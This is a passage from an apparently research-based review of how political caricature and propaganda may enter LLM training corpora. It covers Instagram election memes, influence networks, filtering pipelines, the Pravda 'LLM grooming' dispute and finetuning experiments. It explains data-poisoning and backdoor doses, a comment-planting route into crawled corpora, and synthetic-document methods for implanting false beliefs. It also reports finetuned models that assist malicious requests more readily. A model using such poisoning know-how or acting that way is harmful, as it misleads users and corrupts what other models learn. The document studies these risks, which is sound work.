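*The Meme Is the Message*, by Chang, Chen and colleagues, used a broad sample to estimate how common memes and AI-generated images were, whereas the investigators in the previous cases began with suspicious accounts. The sample contained 239,526 Instagram images about the US presidential election, posted between April 5 and August 9, 2024. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to classify images as memes and an OpenAI detector to flag AI-generated ones. About 10% of the images were memes and 5.2% were AI-generated. Among the 139 most prominent accounts, the shares were 27.6% for memes and 8.4% for AI-generated images.

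The detector's estimate of a 5.2% share is imprecise. Research assistants checked 500 images by hand and found that the automatic labels were right 85 to 92% of the time. The error rate of at least 8% is larger than the estimated share, so the true share could be quite different.

Chang and colleagues conclude that Democrat-leaning accounts used AI more to support their own side and Republican-leaning accounts used it more to attack the other. AI-generated images made up 16% of the material supporting Democrats and 11% of the material supporting Republicans. They made up 15.5% of the material attacking Democrats and 14% of the material attacking Republicans. The two sides therefore differed mainly in how much they used AI for support, and used it at nearly the same rate in attacks. These percentages don't show which party was attacked more.

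The study does not show how many attacks were caricatures of a group. Its example of an AI-generated attack puts Joe Biden's head on a cyborg's body to mock his age and does not portray what Democrats believe. The study treats support and attack as messages about the parties and has no category for claims about a party's voters.

Fabricated attacks on the right also exist, but the ones documented here are again about politicians. "Felmon", one of the YouTube hosts in Tani's investigation, began with videos claiming that doctors had exposed Donald Trump's dementia. None of the cases above is a clear caricature of conservative voters. If these cases are representative of what is online, synthetic caricature should distort models' portrayals of feminists or Black activists more than their portrayals of Republicans. But the cases found depend on what investigators look for, and a fake conservative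 who sounds extreme may be harder to spot among sincere ones.

### Why people make it

Some producers want to discredit a group or win an election, while others use politics to get attention and make money. *How deceptive online networks reached millions in the US 2020 elections*, by Appel, Kim and colleagues, examines 49 networks that Meta removed from Facebook and Instagram. The 36 networks that Meta classed as financially motivated reached 27.7 million Facebook users, and the 13 that it removed for manipulating public debate reached 15.3 million. One of the 13 belonged to Rally Forge, a marketing firm working for the conservative nonprofit Turning Point USA. Its fake profiles posed as Americans with a wide range of political views.

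Money also seems to explain several of the 2026 cases. TikTok concluded that spammers ran the accounts behind the pro-Trump avatars and said it had found no sign of covert influence operations, although outside experts thought it hard to tell who had made them. Each post probably cost $1 to $3 to generate. A casting notice from Virelox offered hosts $26 a video. The operators of the Canadian network, however, had no visible way to make money, and Steel doesn't know what they wanted. Their posting times suggest that they are outside North America, and some accounts had Chinese-language settings.

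A producer's motive affects what kind of distortion to expect. After Felmon's anti-Trump videos began to lose viewers, the same man appeared on a pro-Trump channel, attacking Democrats. Virelox denies any connection with that channel. A producer who follows the audience will tend to supply what partisans already believe about their opponents, including the misperceptions that surveys have measured. Profit-driven fabrication would then mostly add more examples of existing errors, whereas an impostor who invents a new demand, as the 4chan users did, leaves a more recognizable trace.

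### From accounts and views to shares of text

These investigations measure activity in different units, and none of the units is a share of the text about a group.

| Case | Accounts, channels or sites | Output | Views | Main subject | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive networks on Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | 4,714 | 98,583 posts | 245 million | Politics, crime, health and other topics | Appel and colleagues |
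| French propaganda sites | 84 | 2,646 articles | Not given | French and Ukrainian leaders | Icard and colleagues |
| The Wire by Acutus | 1 | 94 articles | Not given | Critics of the AI industry | *The Influence Machine* |
| Pro-Trump avatars | 304 | Not given | Not given | Trump supporters | The Star |
| Paid-actor channels | About 12 | Not given | 45 million | Democratic politicians | Tani |
| Accounts using stolen faces | 293 | 3,201 videos | 22.1 million | The US–Canada trade war | Steel |

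Generative AI has made it easier to produce text in bulk. Clemson University researchers found a network of at least 686 AI-run accounts that wrote more than 130,000 posts to influence the 2024 US election. That is more than the 49 networks from 2020 together posted on Facebook and Instagram in eight months, though the two counts cover different platforms and dates.

View counts are a poor guide to what a model could learn from a video, because the transcript is the same however many people watch it. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* describes 26 channels, but most of the views come from a single channel with over a billion. Fake engagement is also cheap. NATO StratCom COE, a research center that buys it to test platforms' defenses, obtained more than 100,000 units in its latest experiment. A post can also end up in a training set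 without persuading anyone, so it matters little here that the effect of influence campaigns on public opinion remains uncertain, as DiResta (2026) notes in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*.

Video reaches a text corpus only through captions, transcripts and commentary, which can differ from the video. One video in the paid-actor network had a title claiming that New York's mayor was panicking as Hilton deliberately shut down hotels, but the video made the opposite claim. A crawler that saved only the title would collect the false version. The same network drew more than 90,000 comments, which Riddance AI thinks came largely from real people, so sincere responses to a fabrication may well add more text to a corpus than the fabrication does. Commentary can also include corrections. In much of their writing about #EndFathersDay, for example, journalists stated plainly that it was a hoax.

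Appel and colleagues report a useful share, although it measures what people saw. Among Facebook users who encountered any of the 2020 networks in the 41 days before the election, network posts made up an average of 0.3% of the political content they viewed. For the most exposed 1%, the figure was at least 3%. In the earlier example of a party in which 10% of members want to ban cars, a 0.3% share of caricatures would raise a plain average by only 0.27 percentage points, and a 3% share would raise it by 2.7. The networks' effect would probably have been smaller, since many of their posts weren't caricatures. But Meta can't have caught every network, the data predate generative AI, and a particular group could attract far more than an average share.

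Estimating how much of the web is machine-written would help only a little in measuring how much of it is caricature. Hanley and Durumeric (2024), cited by Icard and colleagues, documented a sharp rise in machine-written news after ChatGPT's release, particularly on misinformation sites and other low-credibility sites. Extending such a count to the whole web would depend on detectors, which Icard and colleagues explain often fail on edited text and on unfamiliar models, subjects and languages. Their own evidence is unusually strong because the operators carelessly published their instructions. Even an accurate figure would include a great deal of text that isn't caricature and would miss caricature written by human impostors. Measuring the share of caricature directly would mean sampling web passages about a particular group, tracing who wrote them where possible, and comparing their claims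 with a representative survey of the group's members.

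## Studies of what reaches the training data and how little is enough

A caricature on the web can affect a model only if a crawler collects it and the developer's filters keep it. Outsiders can't check this for most commercial models, because the companies don't publish their training data. Some developers of open models do, and researchers have sampled those corpora to see how much political text they contain and which way it leans. Other researchers have trained models on known amounts of planted text to find out how much is enough to change a model. None of these studies counts caricatures of political groups, so this section relies on related material, mainly partisan documents, state propaganda and planted claims about products.

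### The political balance of open corpora

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled four pretraining and two post-training datasets used to train three families of open models. Each sample held between 145,000 and 474,000 English documents, excluding code and mathematics. Two language models labeled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, and one of them settled disagreements.

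On average, 5.4% of the pretraining documents and 2.5% of the post-training documents leaned left or right. Left-leaning documents were more common in all six datasets. For each right-leaning document, there were between 1.66 and 2.55 left-leaning ones in the pretraining data, and 4.46 and 6.28 in the two post-training datasets. The true imbalance may be larger, because when tested on human-labeled news articles, the classifier identified 75% of the right-leaning ones but only 59% of the left-leaning ones.

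Ceron and colleagues then compared the data with the models. They gave each model 239 statements from European voting guides, each in 72 versions, and scored how consistently it supported or opposed eight policy directions, such as a larger welfare state. They computed a similar score for the documents, and the average correlation between the two scores was 0.88. For Olmo 3, the only family with published data for all the stages studied, the correlation was already above 0.9 before post-training. For Pythia, an older model, it was 0.66 and not statistically significant.

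Ceron and colleagues point out that a correlation doesn't show that the data caused the stances. It also doesn't show that a model matches its own corpus in particular, because the stances in the four pretraining datasets correlate with one another at 0.96 on average. A model trained on any one of them would probably have matched the others about as well.

A document's lean is also a poor guide to whether it describes a group accurately. An impostor's post claiming "we Democrats demand open borders", a sincere essay in favor of immigration and a progressive's caricature of Republicans would all count as left-leaning. The imbalance could still affect how a model portrays each group. If left-leaning writers produce twice as much text as right-leaning ones, and each side writes about the other, a model will learn about Republicans from their opponents more often than about Democrats from theirs.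 The effect would vary by subject, because the left-leaning documents paid more attention to minority rights and affordable housing, and the right-leaning ones to taxation, Christianity and gun laws.

### Propaganda that researchers can trace

State propaganda is easier to count than caricature because researchers can often get the original texts. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected about 530,000 newspaper articles based on Chinese government scripts and about 199,000 articles from an official app. They then searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training dataset, for documents that shared long sequences of words with these articles. More than 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the total. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share that matched ranged from 3% to 24%, depending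 on the keyword.

The difference between these figures matters because a plain average depends on the caricatures' share of the passages about a subject, which can be far larger than their share of the whole corpus. If caricatures of a party made up 0.01% of a corpus, their effect on the average would still depend on how much other text there was about what the party's members believe.

Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. Most of the scripted text therefore reached the corpus through other sites, so blocking the known ones would not have kept it out. Caricatures can spread the same way, as the Father's Day hoax did.

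A corpus can also become less reliable without any increase in propaganda. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, searched the open corpus FineWeb for state-owned or state-influenced news outlets. These outlets supplied 0.36% of its English pages in 2013 and 0.19% in 2025, but the share of those pages that came from outlets under government control rose from 39% to 93%. Much of the rise came after late 2024, mainly because independent public broadcasters began to block crawlers. The figures depend on how the outlets are classified, and with ratings from 2022 the rise is from 33% to 82%. If newspapers and pollsters that report what party members think also block crawlers, caricatures will make up more of the remaining text, even if nobody writes new ones.

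The risk is greater in languages with little text online. Li and colleagues found that state media supplied 17.8% of Uyghur pages and 7.8% of Belarusian ones.

### From a comment section to a corpus

People argue about parties in the comments under news stories, and impostors can join in. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how likely a planted comment is to end up in a training corpus. They worked on stored copies of web pages and posted nothing online. Their estimate multiplies three probabilities:

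0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

Of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that supplies most of the text in open corpora, 3.4% had a comment section. A comment had a 71.9% chance of surviving when software reduced the page to plain text. The page then had a 5.5% chance of getting through the filters used for Dolma 3, the corpus behind Olmo 3. Rules about such things as length and repetition let 28.8% of the pages through, a check for English passed 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier passed 47.1% of the pages that remained.

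Graf and colleagues note that 0.13% is more than Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3, which is 0.067% of documents. But the 0.13% assumes that someone has planted a comment on every page that has a comment section. A campaign that reached one in a thousand of those pages would add text to the corpus from only 0.00013% of crawled pages. The 0.13% is also a share of the pages crawled, whereas the 0.067% is a share of the documents kept. Because filters discard many pages, pages with planted comments would make up a larger share of the finished corpus than of the crawl. The comments, which averaged 37.5 words, would still be a small part of each document, whereas a Wikipedia article consists entirely of Wikipedia's text.

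For caricature, what happens to comments already online matters more. Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, slightly more often than pages with planted comments. The filters judge each page as a whole, so whether a comment gets through depends largely on the article above it. A comment by someone posing as a party member is more likely to pass if it appears under a well-written news story.

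Some developers have a model rewrite web text before they train on it. In Graf's tests, this removed planted gibberish but left about two-thirds of the planted claims. Caricatures are also readable claims, so rewriting would probably preserve many of them, and it might remove clues that the author was joking or pretending. All these figures come from one open pipeline, and commercial developers may crawl and filter differently.

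### What filters do to political text

Developers sometimes filter out political material on purpose. Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026), in *TildeOpen LLM*, describe how the Latvian company Tilde prepared data for a model covering 34 European languages. Tilde first blocked websites known for Russian propaganda, but still found anti-Western and anti-Ukrainian material in the Russian text. It then sorted the Russian documents into 200 clusters by vocabulary and removed those whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT topics, which made up about 5% of the Russian documents.

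A filter like this selects by subject, so it removes accurate text along with propaganda. It removes the Russian documents that caricature gay people, but also much of what gay Russian speakers write about their own lives. The model then has to learn about gay Russian speakers mostly from text in other languages.

General quality filters seem to leave the balance between left and right much as it was. Olmo 3 finishes pretraining on a dataset that is more heavily filtered than its main one. Ceron and colleagues found a political lean in 4.9% of the documents in the filtered dataset and 6.0% of those in the main one, but the ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents was nearly the same, at 1.66 and 1.77 respectively. The two least curated datasets in their study leaned the same way as the others on all eight policy directions, though more strongly on some. These comparisons are rough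 because the datasets also draw on different sources.

The same balance can hide a change in who is speaking. Developers often train quality classifiers to give higher scores to text that resembles Wikipedia or has educational value. Such a classifier will probably score a journalist's article about a party's voters above a post by one of those voters. Filtering with it would remove many crude caricatures, but also many of the sincere statements that could correct the more polished caricatures.

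Neither Graf nor Ceron isolated the effect of toxicity filters, which remove insulting or hateful text. These filters could shift portrayals in either direction. In the earlier example of an invented party, 10% of members want to ban cars, and the text contains 95 sincere passages for a ban, 855 against it and 50 caricatures. If a toxicity filter removed 30 of the caricatures, but also 40 of the sincere passages for a ban because people who want one tend to swear about traffic, support in the remaining text would be 75 in 930, or 8.1%. Most of the caricatures would be gone, but the party would look more moderate than it is. Caricatures that contain no insults would pass such a filter easily. For example, the fake AI doomer's "we don't call 911" is menacing but contains no abusive words.

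### How much planted text it takes

Some studies of contamination find that very small doses of data can affect a model, but many of these studies concern backdoors, which are phrases that make a model misbehave only when they appear in a prompt. A distorted portrayal of a political party would instead be a changed belief, which affects the answers that everyone gets.

The best-known result is about triggers. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Installing a trigger took about 250 planted documents at every model size, even though the larger models saw far more clean text. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic finds 250 poisoned documents are enough to backdoor large language models*, those documents made up as little as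 0.00016% of the training data. Anthropic, which took part in the study, says the finding applies to simple backdoors that produce low-stakes behavior.

There is little reason to expect a fixed number like this for beliefs about a party. A trigger phrase is rare or absent elsewhere in the data, so nothing contradicts the planted documents. A claim about Republicans competes with all the other text about Republicans in the training data, and a larger corpus contains more of it.

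Planted text can also change a model's beliefs. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, planted text that favored one of two options in factual and product comparisons. After alignment training, the models still favored the planted option on new questions, with no trigger. The smallest amount that had a lasting effect in their work, 0.001% of tokens, was for a different attack, in which a trigger makes the model produce gibberish. In medicine, Alber and colleagues (2025) found that replacing 0.001% of training tokens with misinformation led to measurably harmful answers, which standard benchmarks didn't detect. Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues (2026), in *Puppets or partners?*, cite this result in arguing that sustained political campaigns could bias later models, but they report no political experiment of their own.

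Graf and colleagues measured how the effect of planted text on a model's preference depends on the amount of that text and the size of the model. They used three pairs of rivals: Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. For each pair they wrote 60 short questions with answers favoring one side, used 40 as planted text and kept 20 for testing. They pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, then instruction-tuned them on data that contained no planted text. They then tested whether each model assigned an answer a higher probability when it favored the planted brand than when the two names were swapped.

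When planted text made up 0.1% of training tokens, the largest model preferred the planted brand 71.5% of the time, compared with 52.5% for a clean model of the same size. The shift was about 19 points at every model size. When the planted share was only 0.001%, the largest model still shifted by 11.2 points.

After instruction tuning, little of this shift remained in the larger models. At the 0.1% dose, it was 7.4 points in the smallest model and 2.6 points in the largest. With only 20 test questions per pair, 2.6 points could easily be noise. Before tuning, planted text had similar effects whether it was laid out as a chat or as plain text without labels. After tuning, the shift in the largest model was 2.6 points for the chat layout and −0.3 for plain text, which is what caricatures on web pages mostly look like.

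Even these small percentages amount to a lot of text. The largest model was trained on about 52 billion tokens, so 0.001% is roughly 520,000 tokens. At about 50 tokens per comment, that is around 10,000 comments, or 260 copies of each of the 40 planted answers. At 0.1%, the total is about a million comments. If a typical page has 750 words, about one page in 50 would need a planted comment to reach that share. That is close to the 2.4% of crawled pages that have comments which remain after text extraction.

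In one experiment, training on political text changed a model's answers even after ordinary post-training. Waight and colleagues took Llama 2, which had been trained on little Chinese text, and continued its pretraining on state-scripted news. After 6,400 articles, its answers to questions about China were more favorable to the government than the original model's in almost 80% of comparisons. Other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates had a weaker effect, so the scripted content itself seems to have mattered. So few articles were probably enough because the model had little other Chinese training data and because the articles came at the end of pretraining.

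Commercial models behave as if they had learned from similar text. In 75% of blind comparisons, people judged GPT-3.5's answer about China to be more favorable when the question was in Chinese than when it was in English. This is weaker evidence than the training experiment, because Chinese writing may be more favorable to China even without state involvement. Messing, a co-author of the study, repeated the audits on current models in 2026 and found that the core results held.

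| Study | What changed | Hidden trigger? | Dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Low-stakes misbehavior | Yes | 250 documents |
| Zhang and colleagues | Gibberish output | Yes | 0.001% of tokens |
| Alber and colleagues | Harmful medical answers | No | 0.001% of medical training tokens |
| Graf and colleagues | Brand preference before instruction tuning, by 11.2 points | No | 0.001% of tokens |
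| Waight and colleagues | Favorable answers about China's government | No | 6,400 articles in added pretraining |

The brand experiment is relevant to political groups because the planted answers were short, one-sided assertions, as many caricatures are, and their effect carried over to questions the model hadn't seen. A model trained on many different posts about why a party wants to ban cars could plausibly generalize in the same way.

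But a preference between Citroën and Renault has no correct answer, and the web probably contains few direct comparisons of the two. There is much more text about what Democrats or Republicans want. The test also forces a choice between two names, so it can show that a model leans one way, but not whether the model would estimate support for a car ban at 15% or 60% when actual support is 10%.

We also don't know whether instruction tuning would dampen a distorted portrayal of a political group as much as it dampened a brand preference. The brand preference may have faded partly because assistants learn not to favor one company over another without a reason. What a party's voters believe is a factual question, so an assistant has less reason to hold back what it learned in pretraining.

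### The dispute over the Pravda network

The best-known claim that propaganda has already changed deployed chatbots concerns Pravda, a network of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites. In 2024 it published over 3.6 million articles, most of them copied from Russian state media, officials and influencers, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the American Sunlight Project warned in February 2025 that the network appeared to be aimed at chatbots more than at human readers, a tactic the project called "LLM grooming". In March the company NewsGuard reported that leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in a third of their answers.

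Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, dispute both the figure and the explanation. They say that NewsGuard didn't publish its full set of prompts, chose obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and counted answers that mentioned a claim only to flag it as disinformation. In their own test, they put 13 prompts to four chatbots and collected 416 answers. Only 5% of the answers supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site. Almost all the citations came in response to very specific prompts that matched stories on Pravda sites. They conclude that chatbots cite Pravda when reliable sources have published little or nothing on a topic, which they call a data void. They describe the study as preliminary, and 13 prompts on a single day can't establish how often this happens.

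Later studies confirm that data voids are a weakness. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about contested claims that appear on Kremlin-aligned sites but have little or no mainstream coverage. Both models repeated the claims in about 70% of their answers. Of the answers that repeated a claim, 28% of Claude's and 48% of Mistral's presented it as true. The rates are high partly because the researchers chose topics where they expected the models to fail. The think tank Demos studied 3,000 answers from five models about claims by a Russian front group. Roughly one in six supported the claims and 52% refuted them, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026).

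The largest of these studies, *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), doesn't fit either side's account well. The researchers collected 18,263 answers from four AI search assistants during Latvia's 2026 election. Answers in Russian cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states 34.6% of the time, compared with 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. Only 1% of these citations were to Pravda, and most of the rest were to openly Russian state media and institutions, which counts against the idea that a covert network is the main problem. But the hostile sources appeared most often on well-documented topics, so a lack of better information can't be the whole explanation. The researchers mostly blame how the assistants select sources in each language. The answers were generally factual.

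Much of this evidence concerns what a chatbot finds when it searches the web, not what it learned in training. A developer can change search results without retraining the model. GDI tried this by giving Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude. The sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the list and for one with it. Yet about as many answers agreed with the false claim either way (10 and 13 of the 34). The claims may have reached Claude through other sites, or Claude may already have learned them, but the test is too small to support a firmer conclusion. Techdirt's *Automated 'Pravda' Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives* reports that NewsGuard had predicted the claims would get through from other sites, because Pravda mostly republishes claims available elsewhere. Testing for an effect on training would mean switching search off, or checking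 whether models can complete distinctive sentences from the network, as Waight and colleagues did with Chinese state media.

Political groups have data voids too. Pollsters have often asked Democrats about immigration, so a caricature of their views on that subject competes with published figures. Hardly anyone had asked feminists whether they wanted to abolish Father's Day before 4chan users invented the demand, and almost everything written about it since then concerns the hoax. A false claim about a group is probably most likely to shape a model's portrayal on questions like this, where there is almost no accurate text to outnumber.

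## Experiments that train models on descriptions of a group

Planted text can change which of two brands a model prefers, but a model's beliefs about a group of people could be harder to change. The closest experiments look at models' beliefs about people who use AI chatbots. Other researchers have trained models on partisan tweets, words attributed to an imaginary person and descriptions of AI systems. In all of these experiments the researchers control the training text, so the results are better evidence of cause and effect than comparisons of finished models.

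### How synthetic-document finetuning works

In synthetic-document finetuning, a language model writes thousands of documents, such as news articles, textbook passages and scripts, that take a claim for granted, usually a false one. Researchers then continue training another model on these documents as if they were ordinary web text. Sutradhar and Roger (2026) did this for 25 claims in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, with 10,000 documents for each claim.

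A model can repeat a claim without relying on it for anything else, so Slocum and colleagues proposed more demanding tests. These check whether the model uses the claim in reasoning several steps removed from it, whether it maintains the claim when challenged, and whether its activations for the claim resemble those for real knowledge. In Sutradhar and Roger's version of the challenge, the user first asks whether the model is sure and then says that authoritative sources disagree.

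Slocum and colleagues also tested which features of the documents matter. They started with poor documents that contradicted one another, only hinted at the claim and still had blanks where names should be, then asked Claude to revise them with a focus on different features. Consistency and direct statement of the claim mattered most, and realism much less. Political fakes may therefore teach a model something even if they wouldn't fool a person. For example, the pro-Trump avatars on TikTok were easy to recognize because they kept repeating the same sentences, but repetition also makes text consistent.

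*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes models trained on 40,000 documents containing a standard test claim, that Kansas voters accepted an abortion ban they actually rejected. Using fewer documents, or mixing in unrelated text, reduced the trace that a claim left in the models' activations. However, the result of one referendum is simpler than the spread of opinion in a party, and few caricatures are repeated consistently across 40,000 documents.

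The method can also damage a model. Sutradhar and Roger found that models trained on a single false claim became worse at telling real things from invented ones, such as Hogwarts. Such a model might accept many claims it would normally reject, so experimenters need to compare it with models trained the same way on other text.

### Chatbot users with four different motives

In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) took 1,625 scenarios from reports by OpenAI and Anthropic on how people use chatbots. Each scenario combines a field, a user's role and a task. They built four corpora from these scenarios, changing only the users' main motive: helping others, exploiting others, legitimately pursuing their own goals, or just finishing the task.

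In one scenario, researchers use a chatbot to survey the literature in their field. They want to make findings accessible to peers and practitioners in the prosocial version, and to leave out contrary evidence and mislead funders in the antisocial version. A single model wrote all four versions of each document from a shared outline that left the motive blank, so the versions also have the same format, setting and names. Each corpus contained 12,358 training documents averaging just under 900 words.

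The antisocial corpus resembles a caricature. Some people do use chatbots for fraud and manipulation, but the documents portray this as the main use of chatbots.

Kumar and colleagues finetuned three separate copies of the open model Qwen3-32B for each corpus. To measure belief, they asked each copy 30 questions about whether a given motive is the main one. In most questions, the alternative was that no single motive predominates.

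| Text used for finetuning | Answers endorsing exploitation as the main motive |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 6.7% |
| Web text only | 13.3% |
| Web text with 1% antisocial documents | 64.4% |
| Antisocial documents only | 97.8% |
| Antisocial documents that avoid describing the AI's conduct | 100% |
| Documents about misbehaving AI | 7.8% |

The 1% result came from surprisingly little text. The finetuning data contained about 14.1 million tokens, so 1% is roughly 120 documents of average length, and the model went through them about three times. But the other 99% was general web text, which probably contains little about why people use chatbots. If so, almost all the finetuning text on that subject described users as exploitative. The formula for plain averaging depends on the caricatures' share of the passages about a group, which may have been close to 100% here.

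The 64.4% is also a share of answers, so it doesn't measure what proportion of users the model considered exploitative. In a separate question, models divided 100 points of probability among the possible main motives. Those trained only on antisocial documents gave exploitation 67.9 points, compared with 4.6 for the original model. But these points measure confidence in a general claim, whereas a portrayal of a party usually involves a quantity, such as how many Democrats want open borders.

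### Beliefs, suspicion and behavior

A finetuned model might repeat what it has read without representing it as true. Kumar and colleagues tested this with a truth probe, a direction in the original Qwen's activations that separates true from false statements about cities and Spanish translations. They measured the finetuned models' activations along the same direction, unadjusted. In each model, the claim from its own training corpus fell closer to the true end than the three competing claims. When the researchers negated the statements, the model's own claim moved towards the false end and the others moved towards the true end. By contrast, role-play training on the voices of historical figures had barely moved false claims on a similar scale.

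The antisocial models also attributed negative intent to individual users more often. Kumar and colleagues gave the models 300 tasks, each written in a benign, an ambiguous and a malicious version. The antisocial models attributed negative intent to 78% of the benign requests and 99% of the ambiguous ones, compared with at most 2% and 23% for all the other models, including the original. Adding five earlier requests from the same person, whether well-intentioned or ill-intentioned, did not change how the antisocial models interpreted ambiguous requests. A political counterpart would be a model that attributes extreme views to a Republican user even after the user has expressed moderate ones.

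Training models on descriptions of a group behaving badly also made the models behave worse. The antisocial models helped with malicious requests more readily than the others. In a simulated fishery, Kumar and colleagues grouped one antisocial or prosocial model with four ordinary copies of Qwen. None of the 15 groups with an antisocial model kept the fish stock going for 12 months, while 14 of the 15 groups with a prosocial model did. Caricatures of a party could similarly affect both what a model says about the party's members and how it acts when playing one.

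These behavioral results come from models trained on the full corpora. When the researchers varied the dose, behavior tracked the dose less predictably than belief did. At a 1% dose, the original antisocial corpus and the version that avoids describing the AI's conduct produced the same rate of endorsement. But in a game where the model could send up to $10 to a stranger and hope for a return, average payments were $4.38 after training on the original corpus and $5.41 after training on the other version.

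### Tone, misbehaving AI and a second model

The unpleasant tone of text about people exploiting each other might by itself make a model more cynical. To test this, Kumar and colleagues generated emotional stories about good and bad luck in which nobody was responsible for what happened. For example, a late frost either spares a vineyard or kills every bud. Models trained on these stories did not learn to portray users as exploitative. Their written impressions of users seeking advice used the vocabulary of manipulation in 4% of cases, compared with 36% for the antisocial models. However, the bad-luck model sent less money to strangers than the original model did ($2.50 against $3.50), so a gloomy tone does have some effect.

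Hostile political text differs from both the antisocial documents and the bad-luck stories. An insult aimed at Democrats is about people, like the antisocial documents, but it may make no claim about what Democrats want. The bad-luck stories are therefore only a partial guide to how training on insults would affect a model.

Kumar and colleagues also considered whether the models had learned from descriptions of AI systems doing harmful things. As the table shows, training on documents about misbehaving AI left belief in exploitative users almost unchanged. Rewriting the antisocial corpus to avoid describing the AI's conduct did not weaken the belief, although a few such descriptions remained. The researchers used the same finetuning procedure for all of these models, so the comparisons also make general credulity an unlikely explanation.

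The researchers repeated most of the work on Olmo 3.1, another open model with 32 billion parameters. The stated beliefs held up well. In two of the three question formats, the finetuned Olmo models endorsed their own corpus's claim every time. There were several differences, however:

- Prosocial Qwen models expected strangers to return more money than antisocial ones did. For Olmo the order was reversed, with expected returns of $12.60 and $13.20, even though the prosocial models still sent more.
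- After seeing a record of ten unfair exchanges, antisocial Qwen models sent $0.08 to a person but $7.19 to a random device with the same record, which was more than prosocial models sent to the device. Antisocial Olmo models also favored the device ($3.50 against $1.50), but prosocial ones sent it $6.50.
- Groups made up entirely of prosocial Qwen models kept the fishery going in 6 of 15 runs. All 15 such groups of Olmo models failed, and a mixed group with one prosocial member succeeded only 7 times out of 15.
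- The truth probe worked less well on the finetuned Olmo models, though it still generally ranked their own corpus's claim first.

The published Olmo results do not include the test behind the 78% figure, so the evidence that descriptions of a group change a model's stated beliefs is stronger than the evidence that they cause any particular behavior.

### Training on partisan tweets

Kumar's documents are artificial, and AI users aren't really a political group. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2023) trained models on real Twitter posts by Democrats and Republicans. They first had 56 existing models each complete about 2,000 sentences beginning "We are" or "They are", and used a classifier to label each sentence positive, neutral or negative. In pooled results, the odds of a positive sentence were 93% higher after "We are", and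 the odds of a negative one were 115% higher after "They are". In human sentences from four pretraining corpora, the figures were 68% and 69%. Models tuned to follow instructions generally showed less of this bias.

They then finetuned models from three older families (GPT-2, BLOOM and BLOOMZ) on the partisan tweets. Before finetuning, the odds of being negative were 1.8 times as high for "They are" sentences as for "We are" sentences. Afterwards, they were 6.5 times as high. The odds of being positive were 1.9 times as high for "We are" sentences as for "They are" sentences before finetuning, and 4.6 times as high afterwards. One GPT-2 model trained on Republican tweets generated the sentence "They are the evil Democrats who have failed America."

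The researchers trained the smallest GPT-2 seven times on different selections of the tweets to see how much filtering would help. Removing half of the hostile sentences about outsiders, half of the flattering sentences about the writer's own side, or half of both made only a small difference. Removing all of one kind helped more, but the biases returned to about the original model's level, or fell below it, only when the researchers removed all of both kinds. A filter that catches half of the hostile text about a party could therefore achieve little, at least for small models trained on nothing else.

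These results concern sentiment, not estimates of what a party's members want. Most of the tweets were presumably sincere. The study is good evidence that ordinary partisan hostility can shape a model's output, so it is harder to attribute a hostile portrayal to fabricated posts. Caricature might add to the effect, but Hu and colleagues did not separate exaggerated tweets from accurate ones.

### Text marked as false

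Satirical sites often carry a label identifying them as satire, and people who notice it usually don't take the content literally. Models may not learn in the same way. Kumar and colleagues cite *Negation neglect*, a 2026 paper by Mayne and others, for the finding that models can adopt claims even when the training documents mark them as false. Partly for this reason, Kumar and colleagues' own documents present each motive as a fact, without denying the alternatives.

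A model is probably more likely to absorb false claims from satire than from text with an explicit warning, since the cues that satire is a joke are often subtle or appear elsewhere on the site. A model that can explain a satirical article when asked may still have learned from its claims, because during training it only has to predict the words. Debunking could have the same problem. Journalists who exposed the #EndFathersDay hoax had to repeat the claim that feminists wanted to abolish Father's Day, and a model might absorb it better than the correction. But a finding that models *can* neglect a negation doesn't establish how often they do so with political satire.

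A label might work better if it always accompanied false text and the developer kept it in the training data. Sutradhar and Roger seem to have considered this possibility. They put a special tag before each training document and included some true facts so that the tag would not become a sign of falsehood. A satirical site's web address could become such a sign, but copies of its articles on other sites and transcribed screenshots would lack the address.

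### Words put in members' mouths

Kumar's documents state what users want, but an impostor usually acts out an extreme view without announcing that the whole group shares it. Wu and colleagues' experiments with short first-person reactions suggest that models can learn from this kind of text too. At most 1.2% of the reactions contained words naming the belief behind them, yet all ten models shifted 14 to 24 percentage points towards that belief on other kinds of questions.

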